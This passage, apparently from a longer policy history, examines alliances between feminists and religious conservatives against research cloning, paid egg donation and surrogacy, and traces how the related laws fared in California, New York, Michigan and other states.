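Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing Rifkin's statement because "I didn't really know the issues." Michael Lerner, the editor of the Jewish magazine Tikkun, said he had made an error in "endorsing beyond what I actually believed". Norsigian said she regretted "having let my name be signed" to the statement. She, Lerner and the sociologist Todd Gitlin all switched to the Center for Genetics and Society's letter, which asked for a moratorium on research cloning instead of a ban.

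In all, seven of the 68 signers had disowned the statement, forgotten it or moved to a milder one. The Prospect does not report how many signers it contacted, and it acknowledges that some environmentalists and feminists still stood with Brownback, so its article does not show that most signers were careless. Seven was enough for Rifkin's opponents because they included some of his best-known signers. Ronald Green, a bioethicist who supported the research, called such signers "ethically irresponsible", and attention moved away from cloning.

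The moratorium letter lost signers too, although it was more moderate and its organisers had been more careful. They put an asterisk beside the few organisations that had endorsed the letter, to distinguish them from those listed only to identify a signer. Friends of the Earth had an asterisk, but the Sierra Club did not, even though one of its officers signed.

Joel Rogers, a law professor, withdrew because he decided the letter's supporters were wrong about the science and the politics. Herbert Gans, a sociologist at Columbia, said "right to lifers" had misused the petition and so changed its political meaning. Michael Walzer, the political philosopher who edited Dissent, said it "seemed to bring us too close to Senator Brownback's position".

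Rifkin could have prevented some of the withdrawals from his statement by having someone call each signer, explain what research cloning was and name the bill that would ban it. Zinn might then never have signed, and Aronowitz would at least have remembered signing. The list would have been shorter but harder to attack. The calls would not have kept Gans or Walzer, who objected to the company the statement put them in. Walzer said he did think he knew what he was signing.

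Gans's complaint is harder for an organiser to deal with. Critics on the left and the National Right to Life Committee worked in parallel, so the left had no say over the Committee's advertisements. The Prospect, like the biotechnology industry, saw little difference between an open-ended moratorium and a ban. Even where the two differ, voters may never hear of the difference if an ally's advertisement ignores it.

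### Working together against surrogacy

Kathleen Sloan, the former NOW board member, went much further in her cooperation than Rifkin's signers. By her account in Public Discourse, her cooperation began in 2011 at Harvard Law School, after a screening of *Eggsploitation*, a film about the harm done to women who sell their eggs. Some of the audience accused the film-maker, Jennifer Lahl, of hiding an anti-abortion agenda. Sloan, who thought these critics were plants from the fertility industry, stood up and said that she sat on NOW's board, was strongly pro-choice and agreed with everything in the film. She recalls that the audience fell into a stunned silence and then discussed the health risks.

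This answered the accusation more directly than a separate brief or letter could have. The two women spent the next several years travelling together to speak, testify and lobby, and they made a second film, *Breeders*, about surrogacy. The head of RESOLVE, the infertility association, called them the "Dream Team".

In 2014 the Minnesota Catholic Conference lobbied with Sloan against two bills to legalise commercial surrogacy, and the legislature defeated both. The Jesuit magazine America presented this as proof that Church leaders can work for a common cause with people they sincerely disagree with. The magazine gives no vote counts and no evidence that the partnership decided the result. It names Sloan, not NOW, as the partner, so the bishops gained a feminist's credentials without needing a vote by a feminist organisation.

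The task in Minnesota was also fairly easy, because allies trying to stop a bill only have to agree that it is bad. The Conference opposed unpaid surrogacy as well, but the allies did not have to settle whether the law should ban it.

Stop Surrogacy Now, a standing campaign that began on May 11, 2015, is open to both organisations and individuals. Sloan says its supporters include socialists and capitalists, and both supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage. The campaign aims to end surrogacy in every country, and Sloan makes no exception for unpaid arrangements. A feminist who shares Radin's view that women should be free to carry a child as a gift could have supported New York's law but would have trouble joining this campaign.

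Sloan and Lahl had worked together for four years before the launch, while most of Rifkin's signers had only a text to go on. That experience probably made Sloan and Lahl's alliance sturdier, but it also meant that the alliance depended heavily on two people.

### Objections from both flanks

Liebau, a pro-life Episcopalian, objected to the alliance in Ricochet's *Is Surrogacy Abusive to Women?* after National Review Online published an admiring interview with Sloan. Sloan had described surrogates as women who sell their "reproductive labor". Liebau argued that opponents of abortion should not help spread the idea that pregnancy is labour, because a law that makes a woman continue a pregnancy would then be forced labour, or slavery. She also thought that campaigning against fertility treatment alienated women who might otherwise join the pro-life cause, and that the movement should keep to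 demands with wide support, such as a ban on late-term abortion.

Liebau did not want to ban surrogacy anyway, because a friend had become a parent through it, so she had less to lose than the bishops by rejecting the alliance. Protestants were divided over surrogacy. The American Interest reported in 2014 that some evangelicals followed Catholic teaching on it while others considered it pro-family. In Kansas, a Christian fertility doctor testified against a bill to make surrogacy contracts unenforceable with, as he put it, "the bill in one hand and my Bible in the other."

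America's defence of limited cooperation answers part of Liebau's objection. The bishops and Sloan could both oppose the Minnesota bills without adopting each other's vocabulary. This defence is weaker for a shared organisation, which has to publish its reasons under one name.

Feminists feared for abortion rights. Norsigian tried to recruit other feminists against cloning in 2001, and an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes how some responded. Katha Pollitt, who had strongly condemned surrogacy in the Baby M case, called Norsigian's belief that cloning was a serious threat "nutty". Rosemary Dempsey, of the Center for Reproductive Law and Policy, was more cautious. She thought it too early to take a position on reproductive cloning, and worried that an anti-cloning bill might be used to claim rights for the fetus from conception. Most feminists who joined supported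 same-sex marriage, but they could still expect a quarrel with gay-rights groups over surrogacy.

Norsigian responded to the Times story by writing to the newspaper, acknowledging that the two sides held similar positions on cloning but stressing how much they differed over abortion. The Center for Genetics and Society complained that journalists kept writing about "strange bedfellows" without explaining these differences. Its *Reproductive Rights and the Politics of Abortion* argued that the debate had until recently been almost entirely about abortion, and that promoters of genetic engineering were misusing the language of choice. On this view, feminists who stayed out of the debate would leave it to opponents of abortion and to the industry.

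Sloan's reply was more practical. None of the campaign's members could stop surrogacy alone, she wrote, and the industry would gain if they let their differences divide them.

Both replies assume that a feminist can lend support on one issue without strengthening her opponents on another. The cloning campaign gives some reason to doubt this, because anti-abortion groups used the names of left-wing supporters to press Democratic senators. But they did so for a cloning bill, which failed, and nothing in the episode shows that abortion law changed as a result. Dempsey worried about what a bill might say, and a feminist organisation can address that by making its support depend on the text. The pornography campaign is a better warning, because MacKinnon helped write the Indianapolis ordinance, but after the courts rejected it she had no way to hold her allies to the feminist version of the law.

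## Banning payment for research eggs but not for fertility eggs

On March 8, 2006, International Women's Day, women from both sides of the abortion dispute launched Hands Off Our Ovaries, a campaign against collecting human eggs for research. They asked for no change at fertility clinics, although clinics collect eggs by the same procedure and from many more women. Later that year, California banned payment for research eggs but not for fertility eggs. The exemption helped the law pass almost unanimously, but it also gave opponents their best argument for repeal.

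### How doctors collect eggs

Each attempt to clone an embryo uses at least one egg. Many attempts fail, and treatments grown from patients' own cells would need a new embryo for each patient. First Things' *Hands Off Our Ovaries!*, an article supporting the campaign, warned that cloning could require millions of eggs. A woman provides about a dozen eggs per retrieval, so even a million eggs would take more than 80,000 retrievals.

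In a normal month, 10 or 20 of a woman's follicles, the small sacs in which eggs develop, begin to grow, but one becomes dominant and the rest die. The California Senate Committee on Health's *Bill Analysis* (2013) explains how doctors override this process. The woman injects herself with a drug that stops her from ovulating too early and hormones that keep the other follicles alive. Another hormone, hCG, matures the eggs, and a doctor then draws them out with a needle while she is sedated.

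The most common side effect is ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, in which the ovaries respond too strongly to the drugs and swell, and fluid collects in the abdomen. Moderate cases cause nausea and shortness of breath, and doctors can usually treat them without admitting the woman to hospital. The worst cases involve blood clots or kidney failure. In 2007 experts advising California's stem-cell agency estimated that 0.1 to 0.2 percent of treatment cycles lead to serious cases. They found no evidence that the drugs raise the risk of breast cancer and were more worried about uterine cancer, but nobody had followed enough women for long enough to be sure.

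Surveys of egg donors give much higher figures. Sielicki's article for the anti-abortion group Live Action, *Surrogacy campaign group warns against egg donation in UK*, quotes Wendy Kramer of the Donor Sibling Registry. In Kramer's first survey, 30.3 percent of 155 donors reported the syndrome, and 22.4 percent of 363 donors did in 2021.

These percentages are more than a hundred times the 2007 estimate, but they include less serious cases, and they count women, who may donate several times, while the estimate counts cycles. Donors who had a bad experience may also be more likely to answer a survey.

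The 2007 estimate also has weaknesses. It is old, and its data came mostly from infertile patients, which the experts thought might exaggerate the danger to healthy donors. But clinics may never hear about symptoms that begin after a donor goes home. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Facts* (2013) points out that clinics do not report donors' bad reactions to the federal government. The true rate among paid donors probably lies between the two figures, which are far apart.

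### An alliance that left clinics alone

In *International Women's Day*, Pinto (2006) reproduced the press release that launched Hands Off Our Ovaries. The founders included Diane Beeson, a sociologist at California State University, East Bay, and Jennifer Lahl, the Christian bioethicist who later made *Eggsploitation*. Josephine Quintavalle spoke for the British group Comment on Reproductive Ethics. Two Italian feminists, Paola Tavella and Alessandra Di Pietro, who had just published a book against the "technorape of the female body", supported the campaign. They all talked about women's health or freedom without mentioning embryos.

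The campaign wanted a moratorium on extracting eggs for research until women had enough information to give informed consent, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Chicks Protect Their Eggs* (2006). The moratorium would have gone further than a ban on payment, because it would also have stopped women from giving eggs to scientists without pay.

Both sides could want such a halt. Opponents of abortion could expect a shortage of eggs to stop scientists from making and destroying cloned embryos. Women's health advocates could support it as a pause for safety studies, which researchers could carry out on the women already selling eggs to clinics. But the proposal did not require anyone to do the studies. Thirteen years later, women's health groups were still complaining that few had appeared, so a moratorium on these terms could have become nearly permanent.

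Exempting fertility clinics let the campaign avoid a fight with infertile couples. The law professor Lisa Ikemoto, quoted by the California Stem Cell Report (2013), thought payment for fertility eggs was politically hard to limit because "Nobody wants to restrict family formation." The exemption also let the allies avoid arguing with each other about fertility treatment. The Catholic Church objects to IVF and to donated eggs even when no money changes hands, while most women's health groups accept both.

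Exempting fertility eggs from the ban meant the campaign could not apply its argument about risk consistently. Beeson called it "criminal" to encourage young women to take poorly understood risks purely for research, but a woman who sells her eggs to a fertility clinic takes the same risks.

Some campaigners soon blurred the distinction between research eggs and fertility eggs. In the autumn of 2006, a Missouri ballot measure proposed protecting stem-cell research, including cloning, in the state constitution. In a television advertisement against it, the actress Patricia Heaton warned that the measure would let fertility clinics pay women for eggs and that "low-income women will be seduced by big checks". Hands Off Our Ovaries would have let clinics go on paying. Lahl expected the egg argument to make a difference in Missouri, but voters narrowly approved the measure. *Clone threat to women*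 (Franklin, 2006) reported that women's groups in Australia used the Hands Off Our Ovaries name that October to oppose a bill allowing research cloning. Parliament passed the bill in December.

The Missouri contest also brought back the trouble that left-wing critics of cloning had with their allies in 2002. Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation, reprinted statements by pro-choice health advocates in a brochure against the measure. In *Groups' focus is safety of egg donors*, Jesudason and Norsigian (2006) wrote that they were "dismayed" by this. They supported most embryonic stem-cell research if it had proper safeguards. Their statements were easy to reuse because readers cannot tell from an argument about safety what its author thinks about embryos or abortion.

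### California and New York choose opposite rules

California's first restriction on paying for research eggs came from supporters of stem-cell research. Proposition 71, the 2004 ballot initiative that paid for much of that research, barred the scientists it funded, but no others, from paying egg donors more than their expenses.

Senator Deborah Ortiz, a Democrat, closed that gap in 2006 with a bill she wrote with George Runner, a Republican. Ortiz had carried the 2002 law that made California the first state to authorise embryonic stem-cell research, which made it hard for opponents to dismiss her as an enemy of science. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 34 votes to 1, according to the California Stem Cell Report's *Ortiz' Legislation to Protect Egg Donors Goes to Governor* (2006). *California restricts egg donor payments* (Buxton, 2006) reported that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger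 signed it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1260* (2006), as amended that August, justifies the ban by the potential for "exploitation of the reproductive capabilities of women for commercial gain". It also says that the act should not affect any other form of medical care. The bill required researchers to explain the risks in writing and pay for treating any complications. Lahl thought it too weak, arguing in the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *A Press Release Is Worth a Thousand Words* (2006) that only a moratorium would protect women. The campaign did not get what it had asked for, and the author of the law that passed was a leading advocate of stem-cell research.

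In 2009 California extended some of these protections to fertility donors. Clinics had to give them the same information about risks, and advertisements that offered payment had to carry a warning, but clinics could still pay donors any amount.

In June 2009, New York's Empire State Stem Cell Board, which controlled $600 million in research grants, decided that scientists could use the money to pay egg donors. New York was the first state to allow this. American Medical News (2009) reported that the board followed the fertility industry's guidelines, which allow payments of up to $5,000, require a justification for more and cap payments at $10,000. The board reasoned that the risks to donors were much the same whatever the eggs were for. In a statement quoted in The Scientist's *NY to pay for eggs for research*, it concluded that researchers could therefore ethically pay donors "in the same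 manner" as fertility clinics did.

Both wings of the opposition had objected to the plan. In January, Reynolds and Fogel (2009) said in *Letter to the New York stem cell research program ethics board* that they supported embryonic stem-cell research, but they warned of the health risks. Father Thomas Berg, a Catholic priest on the board's ethics committee, called the plan "a gross exploitation of women for speculative research", according to IFRL's *New York to Use Taxpayer Money to Buy Human Eggs* (2009). Neither side could cite a New York law that treated egg sales as wrong in general, and the board could use the clinics' existing payments as its standard.

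### The attempts to repeal California's ban

In 2013 Susan Bonilla, a Democratic assemblywoman, proposed to let California researchers pay for eggs too. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, sponsored the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Bill Analysis* (2013) lists the organisations on each side, among them these:

| Type of group | For payment | Against payment |
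|---|---|---|
| Women's health and rights | Planned Parenthood Affiliates of California, California NOW, American Association of University Women | Our Bodies Ourselves, National Women's Health Network, Black Women's Health Imperative, Pro-Choice Alliance for Responsible Research |
| Patients and egg donors | RESOLVE | We Are Egg Donors |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Equality California, National Center for Lesbian Rights | None |
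| Religious and anti-abortion | None | California Catholic Conference, California Right to Life Committee, Concerned Women for America of California |
| Critics of biotechnology | None | Center for Genetics and Society, Friends of the Earth, Lahl's Center for Bioethics and Culture |

NOW's New York chapter had lobbied on the same side as the Catholic Conference in 1992, but its California chapter now opposed the Church. The pro-choice opponents of payment were mostly specialists in women's health or biotechnology, while the largest abortion-rights organisations supported it. The health groups wrote about hyperstimulation and missing data. Concerned Women for America objected to making eggs a "commodity", but its arguments partly overlapped with theirs, since it also warned that money could lead college-aged women to discount the danger to their health and fertility.

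The Assembly passed the bill by 54 votes to 20. All 20 opponents were Republicans, so the pro-choice groups had not persuaded any Democrats there to vote against it. But Governor Jerry Brown vetoed the bill on August 13. Brown (2013) began his veto message, "Not everything in life is for sale nor should it be." He added that women could not easily give informed consent while the long-term risks were unknown, and that offering them thousands of dollars made the problem worse. He also defended the ban by noting that the legislature had passed it almost unanimously, a vote made possible by the exemption for clinics.

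Repeal came close again in 2016. The Assembly approved a similar bill 65 to 3 and the Senate approved it 26 to 11, but the bill failed because the Assembly did not take a final vote on the Senate's amendments, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2016).

In 2019 the Assembly gave final approval to a third bill by 74 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2019), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. This law, the California Legislature's *Reproductive health and research* (2019), allowed payment only until the end of 2023. Researchers who paid donors had to report how many they recruited, how much these women earned and what complications they had. The campaign had originally wanted to stop retrievals until somebody had data, but the legislature allowed payment for a trial period and used that period to collect data.

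The ban on payment came back automatically on January 1, 2024, because the law that suspended it had an expiry date. No member of the Assembly had voted against that law on its final passage. FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* shows the ban still in force at the start of 2026, and a separate section forbids buying or selling eggs for research. Clinics may still pay for fertility eggs.

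### Whether research eggs need a stricter rule

Korry reported in *California Bill Would Lift Ban on Paying Women for Eggs* that a clinic could pay a woman for her eggs, but a laboratory could not pay her for the same eggs. If she understands the risks well enough to sell to the clinic, she presumably understands them well enough to sell to the laboratory. One possible reason to treat the two differently is that the benefits of the research were still hypothetical, as Quintavalle said in 2006. An infertile patient has a reasonable chance of having a child, while nobody at that time had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

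That is a good reason to ask more of scientists before they recruit women. But it applies equally to unpaid donors, so it supports the campaign's moratorium better than it supports California's ban on payment. It also applies to only some of the research covered by the ban, which extends to all medical research on eggs, including studies meant to help IVF patients conceive safely with one embryo instead of several.

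The bills' sponsors argued that scientists pay other volunteers for their time and discomfort. The Center for Genetics and Society replied that egg providers are not ordinary research subjects, because scientists want their eggs as raw material and are not studying their health. The more eggs scientists get from one woman, the greater the danger to her. Under the bills, a woman would have received the same payment even if doctors retrieved no eggs, and an ethics board would have set the amount. That would have removed her incentive to produce more eggs, but not the scientists' incentive to collect more. Fertility clinics also want many eggs, so this is an argument for controlling egg retrieval for both research and fertility treatment.

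Paying for time also answers part of Brown's complaint that some things should not be for sale. The New Jersey court had rejected a similar defence in the Baby M case because Whitehead's full fee depended on a live birth, an objection that would not have applied to the California bills.

Brown's principle would in any case be a stronger objection to paying for fertility eggs than for research eggs. The bill analyses cite a 2010 Hastings Center report on egg-donor advertisements at American colleges. The average offer was about $9,000 and the highest was $50,000, and nearly half exceeded the industry's recommended limits. Fertility patients may pay extra for a donor's looks or education, but a cloning laboratory has little reason to, so the objection to putting a price on human traits applies more to the trade that California permits. Canada avoids this inconsistency by forbidding the purchase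 of eggs for any purpose.

The ban was so strict that California scientists could not use even a patient's leftover embryos if the clinic had paid the egg donor, so the clinic would probably discard them. Refusing the embryos could not protect that donor, who had already been through the procedure, but it might protect later donors if clinics would otherwise collect extra eggs for scientists. The repeal bills tried to prevent such extra collection by requiring the clinic to settle the patient's treatment before anyone asked about research.

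A stronger argument for the ban is that the state should not add a new group of buyers before anyone knows how the existing trade affects women. Defenders can argue this without approving of what clinics do, and a legislature that cannot stop a practice may still reasonably decline to expand it. But the argument commits them to seeking better data about clinics. The Center for Genetics and Society accepted this in 2019, when it called for a state registry to track the health of all egg providers.

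### From research eggs to all egg sales

Lahl had never limited her objections to research. In August 2013 the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2013) welcomed Brown's veto and said that it had opposed egg "donation" for ten years, which was longer than Hands Off Our Ovaries had existed. *Eggsploitation* was about women who sold their eggs to clinics. Later, when scientists wanted eggs for a technique that combines genetic material from three people, Lahl called for a revival of the campaign. This time she said the demand for eggs came from infertile couples, older women and male couples as well as researchers.

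The Center for Bioethics and Culture sent out a fundraising letter after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States in 2015. In it, the center attacked the idea of "family equality" for gay couples because it would require egg donors, and promised to work "across the aisle" against all buying and selling of eggs. Anyone who joined on those terms would have had to oppose fertility clinics, and many would also have had to quarrel with gay-rights groups.

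Kathleen Sloan, the former NOW board member, kept working with Lahl, but most of the pro-choice organisations did not extend their demand for a payment ban to fertility eggs. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *AB 922 (Burke) Deserves a Veto* (2019), eighteen groups asked Newsom to keep the ban on paying for research eggs. They warned that donors at fertility clinics had suffered serious complications, but they did not ask him to stop the clinics from paying for eggs.

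The list had no religious conservatives, but it included the National Center for Lesbian Rights, which had supported payment in 2013. Such a group could oppose payments by scientists without opposing the clinics that some of the people it represents depend on.

In Britain, where clinics may give donors up to £985 for expenses, the campaign group Surrogacy Concern has asked for an end to all payments, a minimum age of 25 and a ban on advertisements aimed at young women. Unlike Hands Off Our Ovaries, it applies its argument about money and risk to fertility clinics, which collect most of the eggs.

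## Defending surrogacy bans in the United States since 1993

Supporters of New York's 1992 ban hoped other states would copy it and paid surrogacy would die out. A newspaper at the time counted it as the eighteenth state law to prohibit or severely restrict surrogacy contracts. But in New Jersey, where a task force had studied the question for four years, legislators proposed a similar ban in 1993 and withdrew it in 1994 because hardly anyone was interested. Scott treats the New York vote as the movement's high point. Since then, opponents of surrogacy have mostly had to defend old bans or stop bills to legalise the contracts, and religious conservatives have often done this alone.

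### Why the alarm faded

Scott's simplest explanation is that people got used to surrogacy. She compares it to contraceptives, which frightened many Americans in the 1930s and later became ordinary. Even when a father killed a baby in 1995, shortly after the surrogate had handed the child over, there was no political backlash.

The harms that campaigners had predicted also mostly did not occur. By 2009, studies and press reports suggested that American surrogates usually had less money than the couples who hired them, but that few were poor. Many liked earning money while staying at home with their own children. Few were reluctant to give up the baby, and very few regretted the arrangement. After she grew up, Melissa Stern, the child in the Baby M case, reportedly ended Whitehead's parental rights so that Elizabeth Stern could adopt her.

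This evidence is weaker than Scott's conclusion suggests. She takes several findings about surrogates from a Newsweek article, and because nobody had yet studied the children, she relies on research into other kinds of assisted reproduction. She also acknowledges that surrogates in India, whom some American couples were hiring, might well be poor. Even so, by the 2000s the campaigners had few American cases to support their predictions.

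Couples meanwhile signed surrogacy contracts whether or not a court would enforce them. Legislators began to worry that, without clear rules, nobody could be sure who the legal parents were if a couple divorced or refused a baby with a disability. In 2000 the drafters of the Uniform Parentage Act, a model law for the states, removed an option to declare these contracts void because they thought people would sign them anyway. Defenders of bans now had to explain how a ban would protect children born to surrogates despite it.

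### Johnson v. Calvert and gestational surrogacy

The change in medical practice mattered at least as much. In 1990, Anna Johnson agreed to be paid $10,000 to carry an embryo made from Crispina Calvert's egg and Mark Calvert's sperm. Crispina could not carry a child after a hysterectomy. Johnson and the Calverts fell out during the pregnancy, and both sides claimed the baby.

In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the California Supreme Court found that Johnson, who had given birth to the child, and Calvert, who was genetically related to it, each had a claim under state law to be the mother. The law recognised only one mother, so the court asked which woman had intended to bring about the child's birth and raise the child as her own. The contract showed that this was Calvert. Johnson argued that she had a constitutional right to the child's companionship, but the court replied that a surrogate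 is providing a service, not exercising a right to procreate.

The judges also rejected the objections that had prevailed in New Jersey five years earlier. They saw no proof that surrogacy exploited poor women more than other undesirable work did. They likened the claim that a woman cannot knowingly agree to carry a child for others to the reasoning long used to deny women equal economic rights. Lori Andrews had made much the same argument to feminists in 1988.

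Katha Pollitt had attacked the trial court's ruling in The Nation in 1990 as degrading to women, but Scott found that the case caused surprisingly little controversy. It still had a large effect on the surrogacy trade. Agencies and couples turned to gestational surrogacy because it made the parents' legal position more secure and because IVF was becoming more reliable. About 10 to 15 percent of IVF attempts produced a child in 1985, compared with 30 to 35 percent for women under 35 by 2002. Scott reports that 95 percent of surrogacy contracts in the late 2000s involved IVF. More women were also willing to be surrogates when the child was not genetically theirs, and one told a reporter she felt "like a caring baby sitter".

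The critics' argument about the bond that forms during pregnancy still applies to gestational surrogacy, since a woman is pregnant for just as long when the egg is someone else's. Many states soon went further than *Johnson* and recognised an intended mother who had used a donor's egg, so that neither woman had a genetic tie to the child. The surrogate's lack of a genetic tie seems to have persuaded people. Scott finds this troubling because it revives the idea that parents have something like a property interest in their biological children. Those who raise the corruption objection could say that this strengthens their case.

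Courts also weakened some of the bans from the 1980s. In 1994 an Arizona appeals court struck down the rule that made the surrogate the legal mother, because a man could prove he was a child's genetic father but a woman had no equivalent right. A federal court later ruled against Utah's law in a case about genetic parents who wanted their names on the birth certificate. Neither case would have arisen under traditional surrogacy, the practice most legislators had in mind when they wrote these laws.

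### Illinois in 2004 and Minnesota in 2008

Campaigners for New York's surrogacy ban faced almost no organised opposition in 1992. By the 2000s, lawyers, agencies and parents were lobbying for laws to recognise surrogacy contracts, and RESOLVE, the infertility association, had become more active.

The Illinois Supreme Court helped them in 2003 by urging legislators to settle the status of children born through assisted reproduction. The legislature responded the next year with the Gestational Surrogacy Act, which passed the House by 113 votes to 0 and the Senate by 53 to 0. Parents' groups, the state bar association and lawyers who handled adoption and assisted reproduction supported it. Nidhi Desai, a lawyer who helped draft the bill, told Scott that few people and no women's groups had spoken against it.

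The act's limits made it easier to support. The surrogate must already have had a child, the intended parents must have a medical need for her help, and at least one of them must provide the egg or sperm. The act does not cover traditional surrogacy, in which the surrogate provides the egg. Barbara Currie, the sponsor in the House, told her colleagues that a woman who had provided the egg must have the chance to change her mind, but that a gestational surrogate had "no biological connection to the child". Legislators who agreed with New Jersey's judges about Baby M could therefore still vote for the bill.

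In 2008 Minnesota's legislature passed almost the same bill by nearly two to one, after a much harder fight. Social and religious conservatives, including several anti-abortion groups, opposed it. The Catholic Church was restrained, but the Minnesota Family Council called the bill "legalized baby-selling" and complained that it would encourage single people and same-sex couples to have children. Scott found no sign that women's or civil-liberties groups took part on either side. Tim Pawlenty, the Republican governor, vetoed the bill.

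Minnesota's conservatives could still win without feminist partners, as long as they had a sympathetic governor. They lost the vote in the legislature, and the Family Council's complaint about same-sex parents was unlikely to attract the liberals who had voted for New York's ban. Six years later, the state's Catholic Conference lobbied alongside Kathleen Sloan, the former NOW board member, and helped defeat two more bills.

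### Why the women's groups withdrew

Scott suggests that abortion politics drove feminists away. Abortion opponents had found that accusing women of killing babies offended many people, so they increasingly argued that abortion harms women. They said that boyfriends, relatives and clinic staff pressed women into abortions, and that many women later suffered severe regret. A South Dakota task force took up these claims in 2005. Two years later the US Supreme Court mentioned women's regret in *Gonzales v. Carhart*, when it upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion. Scott writes that little legitimate research supports the claim of widespread trauma.

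Feminists had made nearly the same claims about pressure and regret against surrogacy contracts as abortion opponents made against abortion. A feminist who repeated them in 2008 would have made it easier for her opponents to argue against abortion. Harold Cassidy, the lawyer who had represented Whitehead in her surrogacy case, became a leading advocate of the argument that abortion harms women.

Scott presents this as a hypothesis. She concedes that it is "difficult to find direct evidence of a change of heart" and says only that abortion politics probably played an important part. The dates are a problem for the hypothesis, because women's groups did nothing to save New Jersey's bill in 1994 and were absent from Illinois in 2004, while Scott's best examples of the new anti-abortion argument come from 2005 and 2007. The argument was already circulating before then and could have influenced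 some feminists, but it had not yet had these successes.

Another of Scott's observations probably explains more than the abortion hypothesis does. Surrogacy was never a core issue for most feminists, and many had joined the campaign because they were angry about how the judges and experts in Whitehead's case had treated her. Once that anger passed, they turned to other work. The abortion hypothesis may better explain why women's groups stayed away from a contest like Minnesota's, where anti-abortion organisations were leading the opposition, but it does not explain why some of them came back in New York in 2019.

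### New York, 2019 and 2020

In 2019 Governor Andrew Cuomo campaigned to legalise paid surrogacy, which his father, Mario Cuomo, had worked for years to ban. The Child-Parent Security Act would have allowed paid gestational surrogacy and made the intended parents the legal parents. Brad Hoylman, a gay man who had two daughters through surrogacy in California, sponsored the bill in the state Senate, and Amy Paulin sponsored it in the Assembly. RESOLVE and Family Equality, which represents LGBTQ+ parents, supported it, as did the television host Andy Cohen, who had also gone to California to have a child. The Senate passed the bill on June 11.

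Jennifer Lahl, the founder of the Center for Bioethics and Culture, had spent several months helping to organise a coalition against the bill. Desmond interviewed her in *Unlikely Ally* for the National Catholic Register soon after the Assembly let the bill drop. Lahl said that New York feminists who had long campaigned against prostitution had asked Gloria Steinem for help. Steinem wrote to legislators that the bill would turn women in economic need into "commercialized vessels for rent" and make the fetuses they carried other people's property. She raised both the coercion and the corruption objections. Lahl thought the letter was a big step for someone who had not spent much time on the issue, although Steinem had signed the feminist brief in the Baby M case in 1987.

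Sonia Ossorio, who led NOW in New York, also opposed the bill, as did the New York State Catholic Conference. Deborah Glick, a Democrat and the first openly gay member of the legislature, objected that the bill would serve the "well heeled" because surrogacy was so expensive. She also said she found the commodification of women troubling.

These allies were particularly useful because of how Cuomo argued for the bill. According to Lahl, he called its opponents homophobic and said they were denying gay and transgender people the right to have children. The charge of homophobia would have been easy to make against the Catholic Conference, which had opposed same-sex marriage, but much harder to make against Glick, or against Steinem and Ossorio, who had long supported gay rights.

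On June 19 Carl Heastie, the speaker of the Assembly, said the chamber was not ready to pass the bill. He told reporters that the decision had "really relied on the feelings of the women in the conference", meaning the Assembly's Democrats, and that "a handful" of them were not ready. The ban survived without a vote. Lahl credited her coalition, but she was one of its organisers, and Heastie mentioned neither Steinem nor the Church. Still, feminists were more likely than the Church to persuade the Democratic women he described.

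The bill's supporters had already added a surrogates' bill of rights to answer some of these concerns. Under it, the intended parents would pay for the surrogate's lawyer and health care, and she could refuse to end the pregnancy. In 2020 Cuomo put a version with further protections into the state budget. The legislature approved it in early April, as Covid-19 was spreading through New York City, and the law took effect in February 2021.

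Legislators voted on the 2020 proposal only as part of the budget, so it is hard to tell whether the protections persuaded the reluctant members or the budget left them little choice. A member who objected to surrogacy would have had to vote against a large bill covering many other subjects during an emergency. The handful of women who had stopped the bill in 2019 by telling the speaker they were not ready could not easily stop a budget. The pandemic had also closed the Capitol to visitors, which made lobbying harder for a coalition with little money.

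The added protections could satisfy opponents who worried that surrogates had no lawyer or insurance, but not Lahl, who told Desmond that she was not asking for surrogates to get more pay. She described surrogates as low-income women, but Scott's evidence is that they are usually less wealthy than the parents and seldom poor. Lahl would have objected to the contracts even if she was wrong about surrogates' incomes.

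New York repealed only part of its ban. The new law covers only gestational surrogacy, so a paid contract like Whitehead's remains illegal in the state.

### Michigan repeals its ban

Michigan's 1988 law was harsher than New York's. It voided all surrogacy contracts, including unpaid ones. Participants in a paid contract faced up to a year in jail, and brokers faced up to five years in prison. The law banned the business of Noel Keane, the Michigan lawyer who was the broker in the Baby M case.

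A married couple who had not paid a surrogate's fee eventually drew the most attention to the law. Tammy Myers of Grand Rapids could not carry a child after treatment for breast cancer. Lauren Vermilye volunteered to carry embryos made from Tammy's eggs and her husband Jordan's sperm, and gave birth to twins in January 2021. Vermilye agreed that the Myerses were the parents, but judges refused to recognise them as the parents, and they had to adopt their genetic children, which took nearly two years.

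The Myerses helped the case for repeal, as Whitehead had helped the case for the bans, by giving the public a mother whom the law had treated badly. The law had this effect only because it also covered unpaid surrogacy. If Michigan had banned paid contracts but let courts recognise the parents in an unpaid arrangement, the law's defenders could have said that the couple's complaint had nothing to do with the sale of children. A narrower law would also have suited feminists who, like Radin, objected only to payment.

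Democrats won control of both houses of Michigan's legislature in 2022, for the first time in about forty years. The House passed a package of bills in November 2023 to permit and regulate paid surrogacy. Right to Life of Michigan and the Michigan Catholic Conference opposed it, and most Republicans voted against it. In February 2024, before the Senate voted, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under that state's wrongful-death law, and several Alabama clinics stopped offering IVF. The ruling helped Michigan's Democrats, who could present their package as a defence of fertility treatment in general. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the package on April 1, 2024, and it took effect a year later.

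Opponents of abortion were the main defenders of Michigan's ban. That made it easy for Democrats to treat repeal as part of the wider dispute over reproductive rights, in which they had the advantage after Michigan voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution in 2022. In New York, opponents of repeal had kept the issue out of that dispute for a year because some of them were feminists and Democrats.

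### The Texas custody case

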